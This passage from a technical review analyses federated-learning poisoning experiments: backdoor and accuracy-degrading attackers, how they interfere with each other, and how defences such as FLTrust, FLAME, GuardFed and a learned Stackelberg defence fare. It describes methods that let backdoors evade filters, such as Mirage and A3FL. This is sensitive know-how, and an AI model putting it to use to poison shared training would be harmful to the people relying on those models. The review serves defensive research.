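| CIFAR-10, 3 of 25 | 67.7 | 56.4 | 50.9 | 41.3 | 56.8 | 35.8 |
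| CIFAR-10, 4 of 25 | 68.2 | 51.2 | 46.8 | 39.9 | 53.3 | 42.2 |

These are the lowest values among each rule's six results. A few of the paper's "worst case" figures are higher, such as 62.0 instead of 46.8 for the trimmed mean with four malicious clients. The heterogeneity $\rho$ was 0.5 for MNIST and 0.4 for CIFAR-10. When Wang and colleagues raised it to 0.7 on MNIST, with six malicious clients, TQ still reached 92%, while every other rule fell to about 10%, no better than guessing.

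TQ's advantage is against attacks that send large updates. Wang and colleagues enlarged the IPM attack to $3(n-f)/f$ times the honest average, which is seven times with 6 malicious clients out of 20, and TQ removes such outliers. On MNIST, TQ's lowest result always came from ALIE, whose small shifts stay within the threshold. With seven ALIE clients, Huber aggregation reached 94.3%, the median 91.9% and TQ 91.5%. These results reflect the same trade-off between siege and sneak attacks, though it reduced TQ's performance very little on these data.

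The mixed tests had 25 clients. In one set, six clients were malicious, and each used a different one of the six methods. In the other, twelve were malicious, two for each method. Both sets were run with $\rho$ at 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. Every rule lost accuracy as the data became more uneven, and every rule did worse with twelve attackers than with six. TQ stayed well ahead of the other rules throughout.

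When 12 of 25 clients are attackers, TQ's proven $\kappa$ is about 2,400, compared with 6.6 when 6 are, and no rule could have a $\kappa$ below 12. The guarantee still formally covers the mixture, but it permits so much error that we need the experimental result for twelve attackers to judge whether the model remains usable.

We can't tell from these tests whether mixing attacks made them stronger or weaker. The single-attack tests on CIFAR-10 used two to four malicious clients, while the mixed tests used six or twelve, so there is no matched control, such as six clients all using ALIE. Going from six attackers to twelve changed their number but kept the proportions of the mixture the same. A mixture of six methods also has only one or two clients using the attack most dangerous to a given rule, so it may be an easier test than six clients all using that attack.

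All six methods also have the same goal of lowering the model's accuracy, which is all that Wang and colleagues measured. No malicious client was trying to plant a backdoor or had any reason to want the model to work, so the attackers' goals never conflicted even though their methods differed.

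## Experiments on how attackers with different goals affect one another

Experiments have found that malicious clients in the same training run can help one another, obstruct one another or have no effect on one another. Attackers with a common target reinforce each other. Backdoor clients with different targets often block each other's backdoors, although some newer attack methods avoid this. When some clients lower accuracy and others make the model unfair, the loss of accuracy can undo the unfairness.

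Most of this evidence concerns attackers with the same goal. In the studies of independent backdoors, every malicious client tries to plant a backdoor, and only the triggers and target labels differ. In the XFED study, the attackers share a goal and a method but don't communicate. Only the dual-facet attack combines different goals.

### Attackers with a common target

Attackers who want the same target label clearly help each other. Lian and colleagues, who traced most of DBA's advantage to its extra attackers, found this across 875 training runs. They compared runs with the same honest data and the same random selection of clients. Adding attackers raised attack success in every repetition of every setting, by 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points on average. Splitting the trigger among the same attackers sometimes lowered attack success, by up to 16.5 points, even when both versions were tuned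 equally.

The number of poisoned updates seems to matter more than the number of malicious clients. In the DBA setting, a single attacker who injected the backdoor four times came within 6.1 points of four attackers who each injected it once.

Lian and colleagues first chose the length of the attackers' local training to suit the whole trigger. On small networks, the split version then trailed by up to 56.1 points, but with more local training it matched or beat the whole trigger. An apparent conflict between attackers can therefore result from tuning the attack for only one of them.

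Using different pieces of the trigger did not help the attackers get past filters. On CIFAR-10, attack success under Multi-Krum, which averages several of the updates that Krum ranks best, was 9.4% with the whole trigger and 3.0% with the split trigger. Under FLTrust, it was 20.6% and 6.6%. Neural Cleanse instead repairs the finished model by reconstructing a likely trigger and retraining the model to ignore it. When the pieces sat in the corners of the image, the split trigger kept 58.4% attack success after this repair, while the whole trigger kept 35.4%.

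### Eight independent backdoors

In *Non-Cooperative Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) gave each malicious client its own trigger and target class. The eight triggers were blocks of 24 pixels in the top left corner of the image, ranging from a flat 1×24 strip to a tall 24×1 one. Some overlapped heavily, such as a 4×6 and a 6×4 block, which share 16 pixels. In each round, the server averaged the updates of 10 of the 100 clients. The attackers began after the model had converged and took part in every round, so up to eight of the ten updates were malicious.

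| Data | Mean attack success, each trigger alone (%) | Mean attack success, all eight together (%) | Main-task accuracy, one attacker (%) | Main-task accuracy, eight attackers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 99.4 | 84.8 | 87.5 | 84.1 |
| MNIST | 97.2 | 84.8 | 98.9 | 98.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.9 | 76.8 | 77.2 | 76.2 |
| Tiny-ImageNet (200 kinds of object) | 94.3 | 0.0 | 52.9 | 38.3 |

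On the first three datasets, most of the backdoors worked at the same time. Seven of the eight reached at least 79% success on Fashion-MNIST and MNIST, and six did on CIFAR-10. The tall strip backdoor was the weakest on all three, at 27% to 49%.

On Tiny-ImageNet, two attackers could still succeed together, with success rates of 89% and 86%. When a third joined, the first still reached 90%, but the other two fell below 5%. With seven attackers, none reached 0.5%. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the model may have been too small, or the dataset may have had too many classes, for the model to learn both the main task and several backdoors. Accuracy may also have fallen for the simpler reason that eight attackers leave only two honest clients in a round of ten.

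These runs have no matched control, such as eight attackers who all want the same label. But the first attacker always sends one update in ten, so changes in its success rate give some idea of how much the other attackers interfere with it. On Fashion-MNIST, its success rate fell from 97% to 86% when a second attacker joined, then stayed near 86% as more were added. On MNIST, it did not fall. On CIFAR-10, it was 61% alone, 45% with one other attacker, 32% with two others and 56% with seven. The CIFAR-10 baseline is doubtful, though, because every trigger reached at least 74% alone in another experiment in the same paper.

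Nguyen and colleagues also report that average attack success on CIFAR-10 rose from 61% to 77% as attackers joined, which they take as a sign of growing vulnerability. The average rose because most of the triggers added later worked better than the first one, so the rise isn't evidence that the attackers helped each other.

Attackers who take turns seem to overwrite each other's backdoors. In a second experiment, each attacker took part in only one round, ten rounds after the previous attacker, and multiplied its update by 100. Every backdoor worked almost perfectly in its own round. Thirty rounds after the last injection, average success was below 4% on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, whereas a lone attacker's backdoor on CIFAR-10 still worked nearly 70% of the time after 100 rounds. On Tiny-ImageNet, the last backdoor had 99.3% success and the other seven had 0%, but by then main-task accuracy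 was 0.5%.

Attackers can also damage the shared model so badly that their own attacks usually fail. When eight attackers took part for 100 rounds and each multiplied its update by 12.5, main-task accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 19.7% and average attack success fell to 9%. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the same scaling did little damage, and average attack success was above 90%.

Nguyen and colleagues tested only two defences against the eight attackers. Norm bounding had almost no effect. Adding random noise to the updates reduced average attack success on CIFAR-10 from 77% to 56%, but also cut main-task accuracy from 76% to 42%.

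### Why backdoors exclude each other

*Infighting in the Dark* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) found in experiments that three attackers were enough to cause a severe conflict. The attackers had different target classes, knew nothing about each other and could act only when the server selected them. The server selected 10 of 100 clients in each round, so each attacker could expect to take part in about ten of the attack's 100 rounds.

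On CIFAR-10 without a defence, four older attack methods had average success rates of 31% to 53%, with gaps of 80 to 93 points between the most and least successful attackers. One method averaged 31.3% with a gap of 92.8 points, so its average must combine one attacker with a success rate of at least 92.8% and two with rates below 1%.

Li, Zhao and colleagues attribute the conflict to how the model represents inputs. A classifier turns an image into a list of internal features, which it uses to score each class. Older attacks train the model to respond very strongly to the trigger, often through neurons that ordinary images rarely activate. The triggered images have features unlike those of real images of any class. Different attackers tend to use the same spare neurons, so their triggered images are close together in feature space, although each attacker wants a different label.

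A little algebra shows why this is a problem. Let $h_A$ and $h_B$ be the features that triggers A and B produce, and $w_A$ and $w_B$ the weights with which the model scores their target classes. Let $m_A$ be the lead of A's class over B's on inputs with trigger A, and $m_B$ the lead of B's class over A's on inputs with trigger B. Then

$$m_A + m_B = (w_A-w_B)\cdot(h_A-h_B) \le \|w_A-w_B\|\,\|h_A-h_B\|$$

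Both backdoors work only if both leads are positive. If the two triggers produce nearly the same features, the right side is close to zero unless the weights are very large, so one attacker can have a clear lead only if the other's lead is negative.

The direct evidence for this explanation comes from two-dimensional maps of the features. In these maps, different attackers' triggered images lie together, away from the real images of the target classes. The maps alone don't prove that this overlap causes the failures, but the conflict disappeared under two attack methods that keep the features apart, which supports the explanation.

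One of these is A3FL, a 2023 method in which each attacker adjusts its trigger to survive deliberate attempts to make the model forget it. Rivals' updates have much the same effect as such attempts, so the trigger can survive them too. The other is Mirage, which Li, Zhao and colleagues designed themselves. It adjusts the trigger until triggered images have features like those of real images of the target class. The model has already learned to tell the classes apart, so attackers who target different classes no longer compete.

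With three attackers on CIFAR-10, both methods reached an average success of 99.5%, with a gap of less than 0.3 points. When the number of Mirage attackers rose from one to five, average success fell only from 99.1% to 98.5%, and main-task accuracy stayed at about 92%. The backdoors still worked more than 90% of the time 900 rounds after the attack ended. A defender therefore can't rely on independent backdoors to cancel each other out. But in each run all the attackers used the same method and had different target classes, so it is unclear what happens when crude and sophisticated attackers are active together, or when two attackers attach different triggers to the same class.

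Timing may explain why Nguyen and colleagues' attackers coexisted better, even with ordinary methods. They all took part in every round, so each could repair the damage the others did. Their backdoors vanished when the attackers took turns, which fits this explanation. However, the two studies also used different triggers, which could also account for the difference.

### How defences handled independent backdoors

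Li, Zhao and colleagues tested six defences against the three attackers. Besides Multi-Krum and FoolsGold, they used FLAME, which groups similar updates, rejects outliers, limits the length of the rest and adds noise. DeepSight and RFLBAT also separate suspicious models from normal ones. DeepSight inspects the models, while RFLBAT compares their updates in a few dimensions. BackdoorIndicator tests submitted models for a response to inputs unlike the normal data.

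| Defence | Simple backdoor (%) | Neurotoxin (%) | A3FL (%) | Mirage (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.9 | 53.0 | 99.5 | 99.5 |
| DeepSight | 31.7 | 39.2 | 96.6 | 97.4 |
| FoolsGold | 32.5 | 80.9 | 95.3 | 97.4 |
| BackdoorIndicator | 28.8 | 30.0 | 70.3 | 93.5 |
| Multi-Krum | 1.6 | 1.9 | 78.2 | 92.3 |
| RFLBAT | 30.6 | 33.3 | 87.8 | 97.3 |
| FLAME | 1.8 | 41.0 | 79.4 | 95.9 |

The figures are average attack success on CIFAR-10. Neurotoxin, an older method, hides a backdoor in parameters that honest clients rarely change. Only Multi-Krum stopped both older methods, and no defence stopped A3FL or Mirage.

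BackdoorIndicator, Multi-Krum and FLAME each largely stopped one of the three A3FL attackers and missed the other two, which the average success rates do not show. Under BackdoorIndicator, the average was 70.3% and the gap between the most and least successful attackers was 88.5 points. Since success rates cannot exceed 100%, two attackers must have had over 98% success and the third about 11%. By the same calculation, two attackers also succeeded under each of the other defences, while the third had about 35% success under Multi-Krum and 39% under FLAME. In a test with a single attacker, such a defence might look excellent or useless depending on which attacker was used.

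FoolsGold, which penalises similar updates, barely hindered the two newer methods. With FoolsGold, Neurotoxin's average success rose from 53% to 81%, and the gap between attackers shrank from 90 to 22 percentage points. Perhaps the reweighting weakened the dominant attacker and let the others succeed more often, but Li, Zhao and colleagues don't discuss this result, and it did not recur on their other two datasets.

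### Attackers who don't communicate

Similarity is an unreliable clue even when all attackers share a goal. *XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) studies untargeted attackers who have the same goal and method but do not communicate, as when malware infects many phones and runs independently on each. Each malicious client computes an honest update and pushes it in the opposite direction. To judge how far it can push, it uses the usual change in the global model between rounds, which every client can see. Because all the attackers start from the same global model and use the same method, their effects can add up without any contact.

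The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the model lost under XFED and under Min-Max when 20% of the clients were malicious. Min-Max is a coordinated attack in which the malicious clients all send the same harmful update. Without an attack, accuracy was 72% to 75% on Purchase, a dataset of shopping records, and 93% to 95% on MNIST.

| Aggregation rule or defence | Purchase, XFED | Purchase, Min-Max | MNIST, XFED | MNIST, Min-Max |
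|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 67.5 | 35.4 | 81.4 | 17.7 |
| Median | 36.3 | 35.5 | 12.2 | 11.4 |
| Trimmed mean | 43.4 | 36.1 | 15.2 | 13.6 |
| Multi-Krum | 17.5 | 9.5 | 12.5 | 9.1 |
| FLAME | 52.9 | 52.2 | 79.2 | 34.1 |
| FoolsGold | 56.0 | 4.5 | 36.1 | 3.6 |
| FLTrust | 8.8 | 8.6 | 7.4 | 8.3 |

The difference is clearest with FoolsGold, which kept the loss below five points on both datasets when attackers sent the same update but lost 56 and 36 points against XFED. Its performance was also erratic. On Purchase, when the server selected 1% of 10,000 clients per round, it lost about 10 points to either attack. Mouri and colleagues found that FoolsGold did poorly against a few XFED attackers, better against more of them, and worse again against a very large number.

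Coordinated attackers can be much more alike than independent ones. *A Client-level Assessment of Collaborative Backdoor Poisoning in Non-IID Federated Learning* (Lai, Khalil and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack in which all malicious clients pull the global model towards the same prepared model, so in any round their updates point the same way and differ only in length. A defence that identifies attackers by their similarity to each other is therefore a poor choice if the attackers may be independent, even if they share a goal.

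Defences that reject outliers have a different weakness. They are unlikely to reject an XFED update, because each one stays within the range of change that the server normally accepts. On MNIST, FLAME and three other filters lost about 80 points, while the median and the trimmed mean lost 12 and 15. Mouri and colleagues attribute the smaller losses to the way these two older rules discard extreme values for each parameter, which removes part of a harmful update even if the whole looks normal.

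FLTrust was the only defence that worked consistently, because it compares updates with root data, a set of trusted examples held by the server, instead of with each other. In the main tests, the 100 root examples were spread evenly over the classes. When 70% of them came from one class, accuracy on Purchase without an attack fell from 73.9% to 61.9%, and the accuracy lost under XFED rose from 8.8 to 14.8 points.

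XFED did more damage than Min-Max in most of these comparisons. But the two attacks use different methods, and no run compares the same method with and without messages between the attackers, so these results don't show that coordination is useless.

### Lower accuracy and less fairness

The dual-facet attack in *GuardFed* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) aims both to lower the model's accuracy and to make it treat two groups of people differently. In the synchronous version, every malicious client pursues both goals. In the split version, some clients attack accuracy and others attack fairness, so only this version has malicious clients with different goals.

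To attack fairness, a client swaps the group labels in its training data, for instance marking women as men, and then trains as usual. To attack accuracy, it uses IPM. Li, Zhou and colleagues measured unfairness mainly by the equal-opportunity gap. This is the difference between the two groups in how often the model gives a positive prediction to people who should get one:

$$\bigl|\Pr(\hat y=1\mid a=0,\,y=1)-\Pr(\hat y=1\mid a=1,\,y=1)\bigr|$$

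Here $a$ is the group, $y$ the true outcome and $\hat y$ the prediction. A gap of 0 is best, but a model that gives everyone the same answer also has a gap of 0, so Li, Zhou and colleagues trust this measure only if accuracy exceeds 60% on the COMPAS reoffending data or 80% on the Adult income data.

The server selected 20 of 100 clients per round. In every attack, 20% of clients were malicious, so the total number of attackers was the same whether they pursued one goal or two. Each cell gives accuracy in per cent, followed by the equal-opportunity gap, for evenly distributed data.

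| Data and defence | No attack | Fairness attack only | Accuracy attack only | Same clients do both | Two separate groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, averaging | 65.6 / 0.118 | 65.0 / 0.193 | 52.3 / 0.056 | 55.8 / 0.054 | 55.5 / 0.103 |
| COMPAS, median | 65.8 / 0.127 | 65.7 / 0.165 | 65.7 / 0.186 | 65.8 / 0.165 | 65.7 / 0.211 |
| COMPAS, FLTrust | 64.5 / 0.103 | 63.7 / 0.196 | 64.2 / 0.190 | 63.7 / 0.196 | 63.4 / 0.197 |
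| COMPAS, GuardFed | 65.9 / 0.044 | 65.4 / 0.004 | 65.8 / 0.047 | 65.5 / 0.044 | 65.8 / 0.048 |
| Adult, averaging | 83.1 / 0.018 | 81.8 / 0.216 | 76.6 / 0.001 | 78.3 / 0.003 | 78.4 / 0.018 |
| Adult, median | 82.6 / 0.028 | 82.7 / 0.072 | 83.2 / 0.018 | 83.4 / 0.049 | 83.4 / 0.020 |
| Adult, FLTrust | 82.4 / 0.274 | 82.6 / 0.309 | 82.6 / 0.298 | 82.7 / 0.327 | 81.8 / 0.214 |
| Adult, GuardFed | 83.7 / 0.022 | 83.8 / 0.004 | 83.8 / 0.053 | 83.7 / 0.026 | 83.7 / 0.051 |

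With plain averaging, attacks on fairness and accuracy weaken each other. On Adult, the fairness attack alone produced a fairness gap of 0.216. When a separate group also attacked accuracy, the gap was only 0.018, the same as without any attack. Part of that drop could come from having fewer fairness attackers. But the gap was even smaller, at 0.003, when all the malicious clients pursued both goals, so the accuracy attack must have caused much of the drop. With the same number of clients, adding the fairness attack also reduced the damage to accuracy from 6.4 points to 4.8 on Adult and from 13.3 to 9.7 on COMPAS.

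With the median, the accuracy attack failed and only the effect on fairness remained. On COMPAS, the two groups together caused a larger gap (0.211) than either attack alone (0.165 and 0.186), which looks like cooperation. On Adult, they caused a much smaller gap than the fairness attack alone. On unevenly distributed data, the split attack never exceeded both single attacks. Attackers with different goals therefore appeared to help each other in only one of the four settings.

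Small differences in this table mean little. With GuardFed, the gap on COMPAS was 0.044 without an attack and 0.004 under the fairness attack, so the model was fairer under attack. Unless the attack itself improved fairness, chance can shift the gap by about 0.04. The FLTrust results on COMPAS are identical under the fairness attack and the synchronous attack for this measure, accuracy and a second fairness measure. This is unlikely for separate training runs and suggests either an error or that the accuracy part of the synchronous attack had no effect.

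A defence can harm fairness more than the attack it is meant to stop. On Adult, FLTrust's fairness gap was already 0.274 without an attack, compared with 0.018 for plain averaging, so its large gaps under attack come mainly from the defence itself.

### How GuardFed scores clients

GuardFed extends FLTrust's idea by checking each client against both goals. The server holds root data amounting to 1% of the training data and generates another 4% artificially. For this it uses a statistical model of how each column of the table varies and how the columns are related. It then trains a reference model on these data, with a weight for each example:

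$$\text{weight} = \frac{\Pr(a)\Pr(y)}{\Pr(a,y)}$$

The weights remove the statistical link between group and outcome. Suppose half of the people belong to a group and 30% of everyone has the favourable outcome, but only 10% of everyone is in the group and has that outcome. If group and outcome were unrelated, that share would be 15%, so each of these people gets a weight of 1.5.

In every round, the server gives each client $n$ a trust score:

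$$\text{Trust}_n = \max\bigl(0,\cos(\Delta_n,\Delta_s)\bigr)\,e^{-\tau\,\text{Fair}_n}$$

The first factor is FLTrust's cosine weight, computed between the client's update $\Delta_n$ and the reference update $\Delta_s$. In the second factor, $\text{Fair}_n$ is the equal-opportunity gap of the client's own model on the server's data, and $\tau$ sets how strongly unfairness counts. The server averages only the updates whose score exceeds a threshold.

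For example, take $\tau=5$ and two clients whose updates both have a cosine of 0.8 with the reference. The first has a gap of 0.05 and scores 0.62. The second has a gap of 0.3 and scores 0.18, so a threshold between these values would exclude it. Because the server multiplies the two factors, a client that does very badly on either one gets a low score. A client that reverses its update, for instance, scores zero however fair its model is. The method doesn't require knowing which attack is under way or how many clients are using it.

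GuardFed kept its accuracy under both versions of the dual-facet attack, and its gap never exceeded 0.055, even on unevenly distributed data. On COMPAS, this was far better than the median or FLTrust. On Adult, the median did about as well against the split attack, with gaps of 0.020 and 0.018 against GuardFed's 0.051 and 0.015. GuardFed's clearest advantage on Adult was against the fairness attack alone. Some of its lead on COMPAS does not come from resisting attackers, since its gap there was already the smallest when every client was honest.

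Li, Zhou and colleagues then raised the share of malicious clients to 50%, using the split attack on uneven data. Accuracy varied by less than 1.5%, and the gap peaked at about 0.08 on Adult and 0.05 on COMPAS. The results were more sensitive to $\tau$, and at $\tau=50$ the model broke down under the split attack. At that value, a gap of only 0.05 cuts a client's score by 92%, so the server probably rejected many honest clients as well.

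The trust score covers only the two kinds of harm its designers had in mind. A backdoor client could still score well if its update agreed with the reference and its model treated both groups alike, but Li, Zhou and colleagues did not test such a client. They also did not test attackers that adapt to the score, such as a client that tries to keep its model's gap between the groups just small enough to pass.

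## Experiments with accuracy-damaging and backdoor attackers together

Li, Li and colleagues' 2024 meta-Stackelberg study is the main experiment that combines untargeted attackers and backdoor clients in one training run. Adding an untargeted attacker seldom made a backdoor more successful. The defences that failed to stop the backdoor in a mixed run had also failed when the backdoor clients were alone. Li, Li and colleagues also introduced a defence that learns its settings by training against simulated attackers. It had the best overall results, but its training had included every attack in the mixtures.

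### Four attacks and two mixtures

Li, Li and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients, and the server picked 10 of them at random in each round. They ran two untargeted attacks, LMP and IPM with a factor of 2, and two backdoor attacks, DBA and BFL. DBA split the trigger into four pieces. In BFL, the standard backdoor, each malicious client trains on images with the whole trigger and does not scale up its update. They tested each attack alone, then IPM with BFL and LMP with DBA.

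By default, 10 clients used the untargeted attack, 5 used BFL and 20 used DBA. The IPM+BFL run would then have 15 malicious clients and the LMP+DBA run 30. These counts are uncertain because the study's appendix gives 20 untargeted attackers as the default. The appendix also describes the clients' data as IID, while the main text describes them as non-IID. With 10 IPM and 5 BFL clients, only about a quarter of the rounds would include both kinds of attacker.

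The server held 200 root examples. Li, Li and colleagues compared their learned defence (last column) with plain averaging, the trimmed mean, FLTrust, norm bounding followed by the median, and FLTrust followed by NeuroClip, a form of neuron clipping. Each cell gives main-task accuracy and then attack success rate, both in per cent, after 500 rounds.

| Attack | Averaging | Trimmed mean | FLTrust | Norm bounding + median | FLTrust + NeuroClip | Learned defence |
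|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8 / 10.0 | 70.9 / 10.8 | 71.4 / 10.7 | 52.8 / 12.1 | 71.0 / 10.6 | 70.5 / 10.0 |
| IPM | 13.7 / 3.1 | 65.4 / 11.7 | 68.3 / 10.5 | 51.7 / 12.2 | 66.6 / 9.7 | 68.6 / 6.4 |
| LMP | 11.2 / 11.7 | 62.2 / 10.3 | 70.7 / 9.9 | 51.4 / 12.1 | 70.8 / 10.4 | 71.1 / 3.7 |
| BFL | 71.4 / 100 | 70.3 / 100 | 71.5 / 100 | 52.0 / 53.4 | 71.0 / 10.6 | 71.1 / 1.4 |
| DBA | 70.1 / 78.2 | 69.0 / 77.4 | 70.1 / 80.5 | 49.4 / 62.6 | 66.2 / 99.5 | 67.0 / 28.4 |
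| IPM + BFL | 31.0 / 82.2 | 64.2 / 100 | 69.1 / 100 | 51.0 / 57.8 | 68.2 / 2.7 | 69.5 / 0.3 |
| LMP + DBA | 11.2 / 18.2 | 64.4 / 73.1 | 70.1 / 76.2 | 48.4 / 63.4 | 60.3 / 84.2 | 69.3 / 21.4 |

Even without an attack, the model gave the attacker's label to 10% to 12% of triggered images, as one would expect with ten classes. An attack success rate of about 10% therefore means the backdoor failed.

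Li, Li and colleagues used the same initial model and the same random choices of clients and data in every run, which makes the columns easier to compare. They don't report how much the results vary over repeated runs, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

### Most of the failures came from the backdoor alone

FLTrust kept accuracy at 69% against IPM and BFL together, but the backdoor worked every time. Measuring accuracy alone would miss this failure. The backdoor also worked every time when the five BFL clients were the only attackers, so IPM did not cause the failure. The trimmed mean shows the same pattern.

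FLTrust with NeuroClip did well against IPM+BFL, with 68% accuracy and 2.7% attack success, but badly against LMP+DBA, with 84% attack success. Attack success was even higher, at 99.5%, against DBA alone, so combining DBA with LMP did not cause the failure.

NeuroClip seems to have made DBA more effective. The attack's success rate rose from 80.5% with FLTrust alone to 99.5% when Li, Li and colleagues added NeuroClip, and from 76.2% to 84.2% in the mixed run. They don't discuss these increases. Perhaps capping the neurons' outputs weakened the evidence for the correct class more than it weakened the trigger's effect.

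The six defences and two mixtures give 12 comparisons between a backdoor alone and the same backdoor plus an untargeted attack. With the untargeted attack added, the backdoor's success rate fell in eight cases and stayed at 100% in two. It rose by 4.4 points in one case with norm bounding and by 0.8 points in one with the median. The two cases at 100% can't show whether IPM helped the backdoor, because the success rate couldn't go any higher.

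The table shows only one clear case of two attacks doing more damage together than the sum of their separate effects, and it is in accuracy. With FLTrust and NeuroClip, LMP alone lowered accuracy by 0.3 points and DBA alone lowered it by 4.8, but together they lowered it by 10.7. This may have nothing to do with the difference in goals, because the mixed run had more malicious clients than either single run, and Li, Li and colleagues ran no matched control, such as 30 clients that all used DBA.

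FLTrust with NeuroClip has the same accuracy and attack success under BFL as with no attack, to four decimal places. Five clients training on poisoned images should change the model at least a little, so one of these results may be a copying error and needs checking. If it is an error, we don't know how well this defence handles BFL alone, though its result against IPM+BFL still suggests that it can stop the BFL backdoor.

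### When an untargeted attack weakens a backdoor

Attack success fell most under plain averaging, from 78.2% with DBA alone to 18.2% when LMP was also present. But accuracy with both attacks was only 11%, about what guessing would give. The model could no longer classify ordinary images, and it hardly responded to the trigger either. A low attack success rate is therefore evidence for a defence only if the model still works.

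IPM and BFL interfered less. Under plain averaging, the backdoor still worked on 82% of triggered images even though accuracy had fallen to 31%. A model can evidently keep a simple association between a trigger and a label after losing much of its ability to classify ordinary images.

Accuracy in this run was higher than the 13.7% under IPM alone, so the backdoor clients may have reduced the damage from IPM, just as the fairness attackers in the GuardFed experiments reduced the damage to accuracy. The reason isn't obvious, because the total number of clients was fixed. The backdoor clients replaced honest ones, so they can't have lowered the IPM clients' share of the total.

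The IPM result is also odd in itself. Suppose a round includes nine honest clients, whose average update is $h$, and one IPM client, which sends $-2h$. The average of all ten is

$$\frac{9h-2h}{10}=0.7h$$

so the model should still improve, only more slowly. With two IPM clients the result is $0.4h$, which still points the right way. An accuracy of 13.7% suggests that the attack was stronger than its description, or that it broke something in the network other than the direction of training. Either way, I would not put much weight on the exact size of the interaction.

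When a defence kept the model usable, the untargeted attack had a smaller effect on the backdoor. LMP lowered DBA's success by about 4 points under FLTrust and the trimmed mean, 7 points under the learned defence and 15 points under FLTrust with NeuroClip. This makes sense because the direction that LMP pushes against includes the backdoor, so a defence that removes most of LMP's influence also removes most of this side effect. A server that blocks untargeted attackers may therefore be left with a backdoor close to full strength.

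### Tuning fixed defences by hand

Li, Li and colleagues also tried norm bounding and NeuroClip separately, with several settings. Each cell again gives accuracy and attack success as percentages.

| Defence and setting | DBA | IPM + BFL |
|---|---|---|
| Norm limit 0.2 | 63.1 / 99.9 | 60.6 / 51.2 |
| Norm limit 0.1 | 51.9 / 69.9 | 49.2 / 21.0 |
| Norm limit 0.05 | 36.1 / 43.9 | 36.1 / 22.5 |
| NeuroClip range 10 | 62.2 / 99.7 | 10.0 / 0.2 |
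| NeuroClip range 6 | 61.4 / 99.8 | 10.0 / 0.0 |
| NeuroClip range 1 | 25.2 / 0.0 | 10.0 / 0.0 |

Tight norm limits weakened the backdoor but also slowed ordinary training. Against IPM+BFL, NeuroClip alone protected against the backdoor but left a useless model, because it repairs the model and does not counter IPM during training. Together with the main results, this explains why FLTrust with NeuroClip worked on that mixture. FLTrust preserved accuracy, but it needed NeuroClip to protect against the backdoor.

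Li, Li and colleagues argue that attacks which interfere with each other make manual defence impossible. Their results are less discouraging, since a fixed combination came within 1.3 points of the learned defence's accuracy on IPM+BFL and nearly eliminated the backdoor. But they are right that tuning is a practical problem. They chose the settings for the two combined defences by accuracy minus attack success, and a real server can't measure attack success without knowing the trigger.

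Even with this advantage, norm bounding with the median may have been a weak baseline. Against IPM+BFL it scored about −7 by that measure, while norm bounding alone, with a limit of 0.1, scored 28.

### How the learned defence works

The learned defence adjusts three settings of existing defences in every round: the limit on update length, the share of values that a trimmed mean drops, and the strength of NeuroClip or pruning. It adds no new aggregation rule. A neural network, called the policy, takes the last two hidden layers of the global model as input and outputs the three settings.

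Li, Li and colleagues model the server and attacker as players in a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other then chooses its best reply. The server moves first because attackers may learn its defence. It doesn't know the attacker's type $\xi$, which covers goal and method, but it has a list of possible types and a probability $Q$ for each. *A First Order Meta Stackelberg Method for Robust Federated Learning* (2023) had already presented this approach as a defence against simultaneous model poisoning and backdoor attacks.

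An ordinary solution would be one policy that does best on average over all types. That policy would stay the same even after the server had seen evidence of the actual attack. Li, Li and colleagues instead look for a policy that becomes good after a little further training:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim Q}\,\mathbb{E}_\tau\Bigl[J_D\bigl(\theta+\eta\hat\nabla J_D(\tau),\;\phi^*_\xi,\;\xi\bigr)\Bigr]$$

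Here $\theta$ stands for the policy's parameters and $\tau$ for a record of training under attack. $J_D$ is the server's total reward, with later rounds counting slightly less. The term $\eta\hat\nabla J_D(\tau)$ is the adjustment the server makes after seeing $\tau$, and $\phi^*_\xi$ is the best reply of an attacker of type $\xi$.

The server finds and uses such a policy as follows.

1. It expands its root data into a large artificial training set. For CIFAR-10, it rotates and recolours the images, trains a diffusion model (an image generator) on the results, and generates more.
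2. It simulates federated learning on these data with 10 clients instead of 100. In each of 100 iterations it draws 10 attacks from its list and trains a copy of the policy against each.
3. It moves the shared policy by the average change in the copies. If one parameter starts at 0 and training moves it to 4 against one attack and to −2 against another, the shared value becomes 1.
4. When real training begins, it starts from the shared policy and keeps adjusting it. The CIFAR-10 experiments allowed 100 rounds for this.

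To adjust the policy during real training, the server needs a reward, so it must estimate how well the attackers are doing. It knows neither the trigger nor the target label for certain. It therefore uses simulated triggers and assumes the label that suits the attackers best:

$$F''(w)=\min_c\Bigl[\operatorname{mean}_{i\in T}\, \ell\bigl(w,(\hat x_i,c)\bigr)\Bigr]-\operatorname{mean}_{i\in U} f(w,D_i)$$

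The first part of $F''$ is the model's loss on triggered images $\hat x_i$ when the desired label is $c$, for whichever $c$ gives the lowest loss. The second part is the loss on ordinary data. A low $F''$ is good for the attackers. The formula allows only one target label at a time, so it doesn't represent independent backdoor clients who want different labels.

The server needed both to practise its policy in simulation and to adjust it during real training. Under IPM on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 12.8% when the server used the practised policy without adjusting it, 37.6% when it adjusted a random policy without practice, and 68.6% when it did both. The simulation evidently differed greatly from real training, so the defence works only if the attacks don't ruin the model before the policy has adapted.

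### Why the theory says little about mixtures

Li, Li and colleagues proved that their learning procedure converges, under several assumptions. One is that the game is strictly competitive, so that anything good for the attacker is bad for the server by a fixed proportion:

$$r_D = c\,r_A + d,\qquad c<0$$

where $r_D$ and $r_A$ are the rewards of server and attacker. This fits an untargeted attacker. It doesn't fit a backdoor client that wants to stay hidden, because the client and the server both gain when main-task accuracy rises.

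A second result concerns attacks that were missing from practice. Let $\hat V$ be the server's average score over $m$ practised attacks and $\hat V_{m+1}$ its score on a new one, with the same starting policy. Then

$$|\hat V_{m+1}-\hat V|\le 2\eta G^2\,\operatorname{mean}_i u_i+\bigl(1+\gamma+\dots+\gamma^{H-1}\bigr)\,u_0$$

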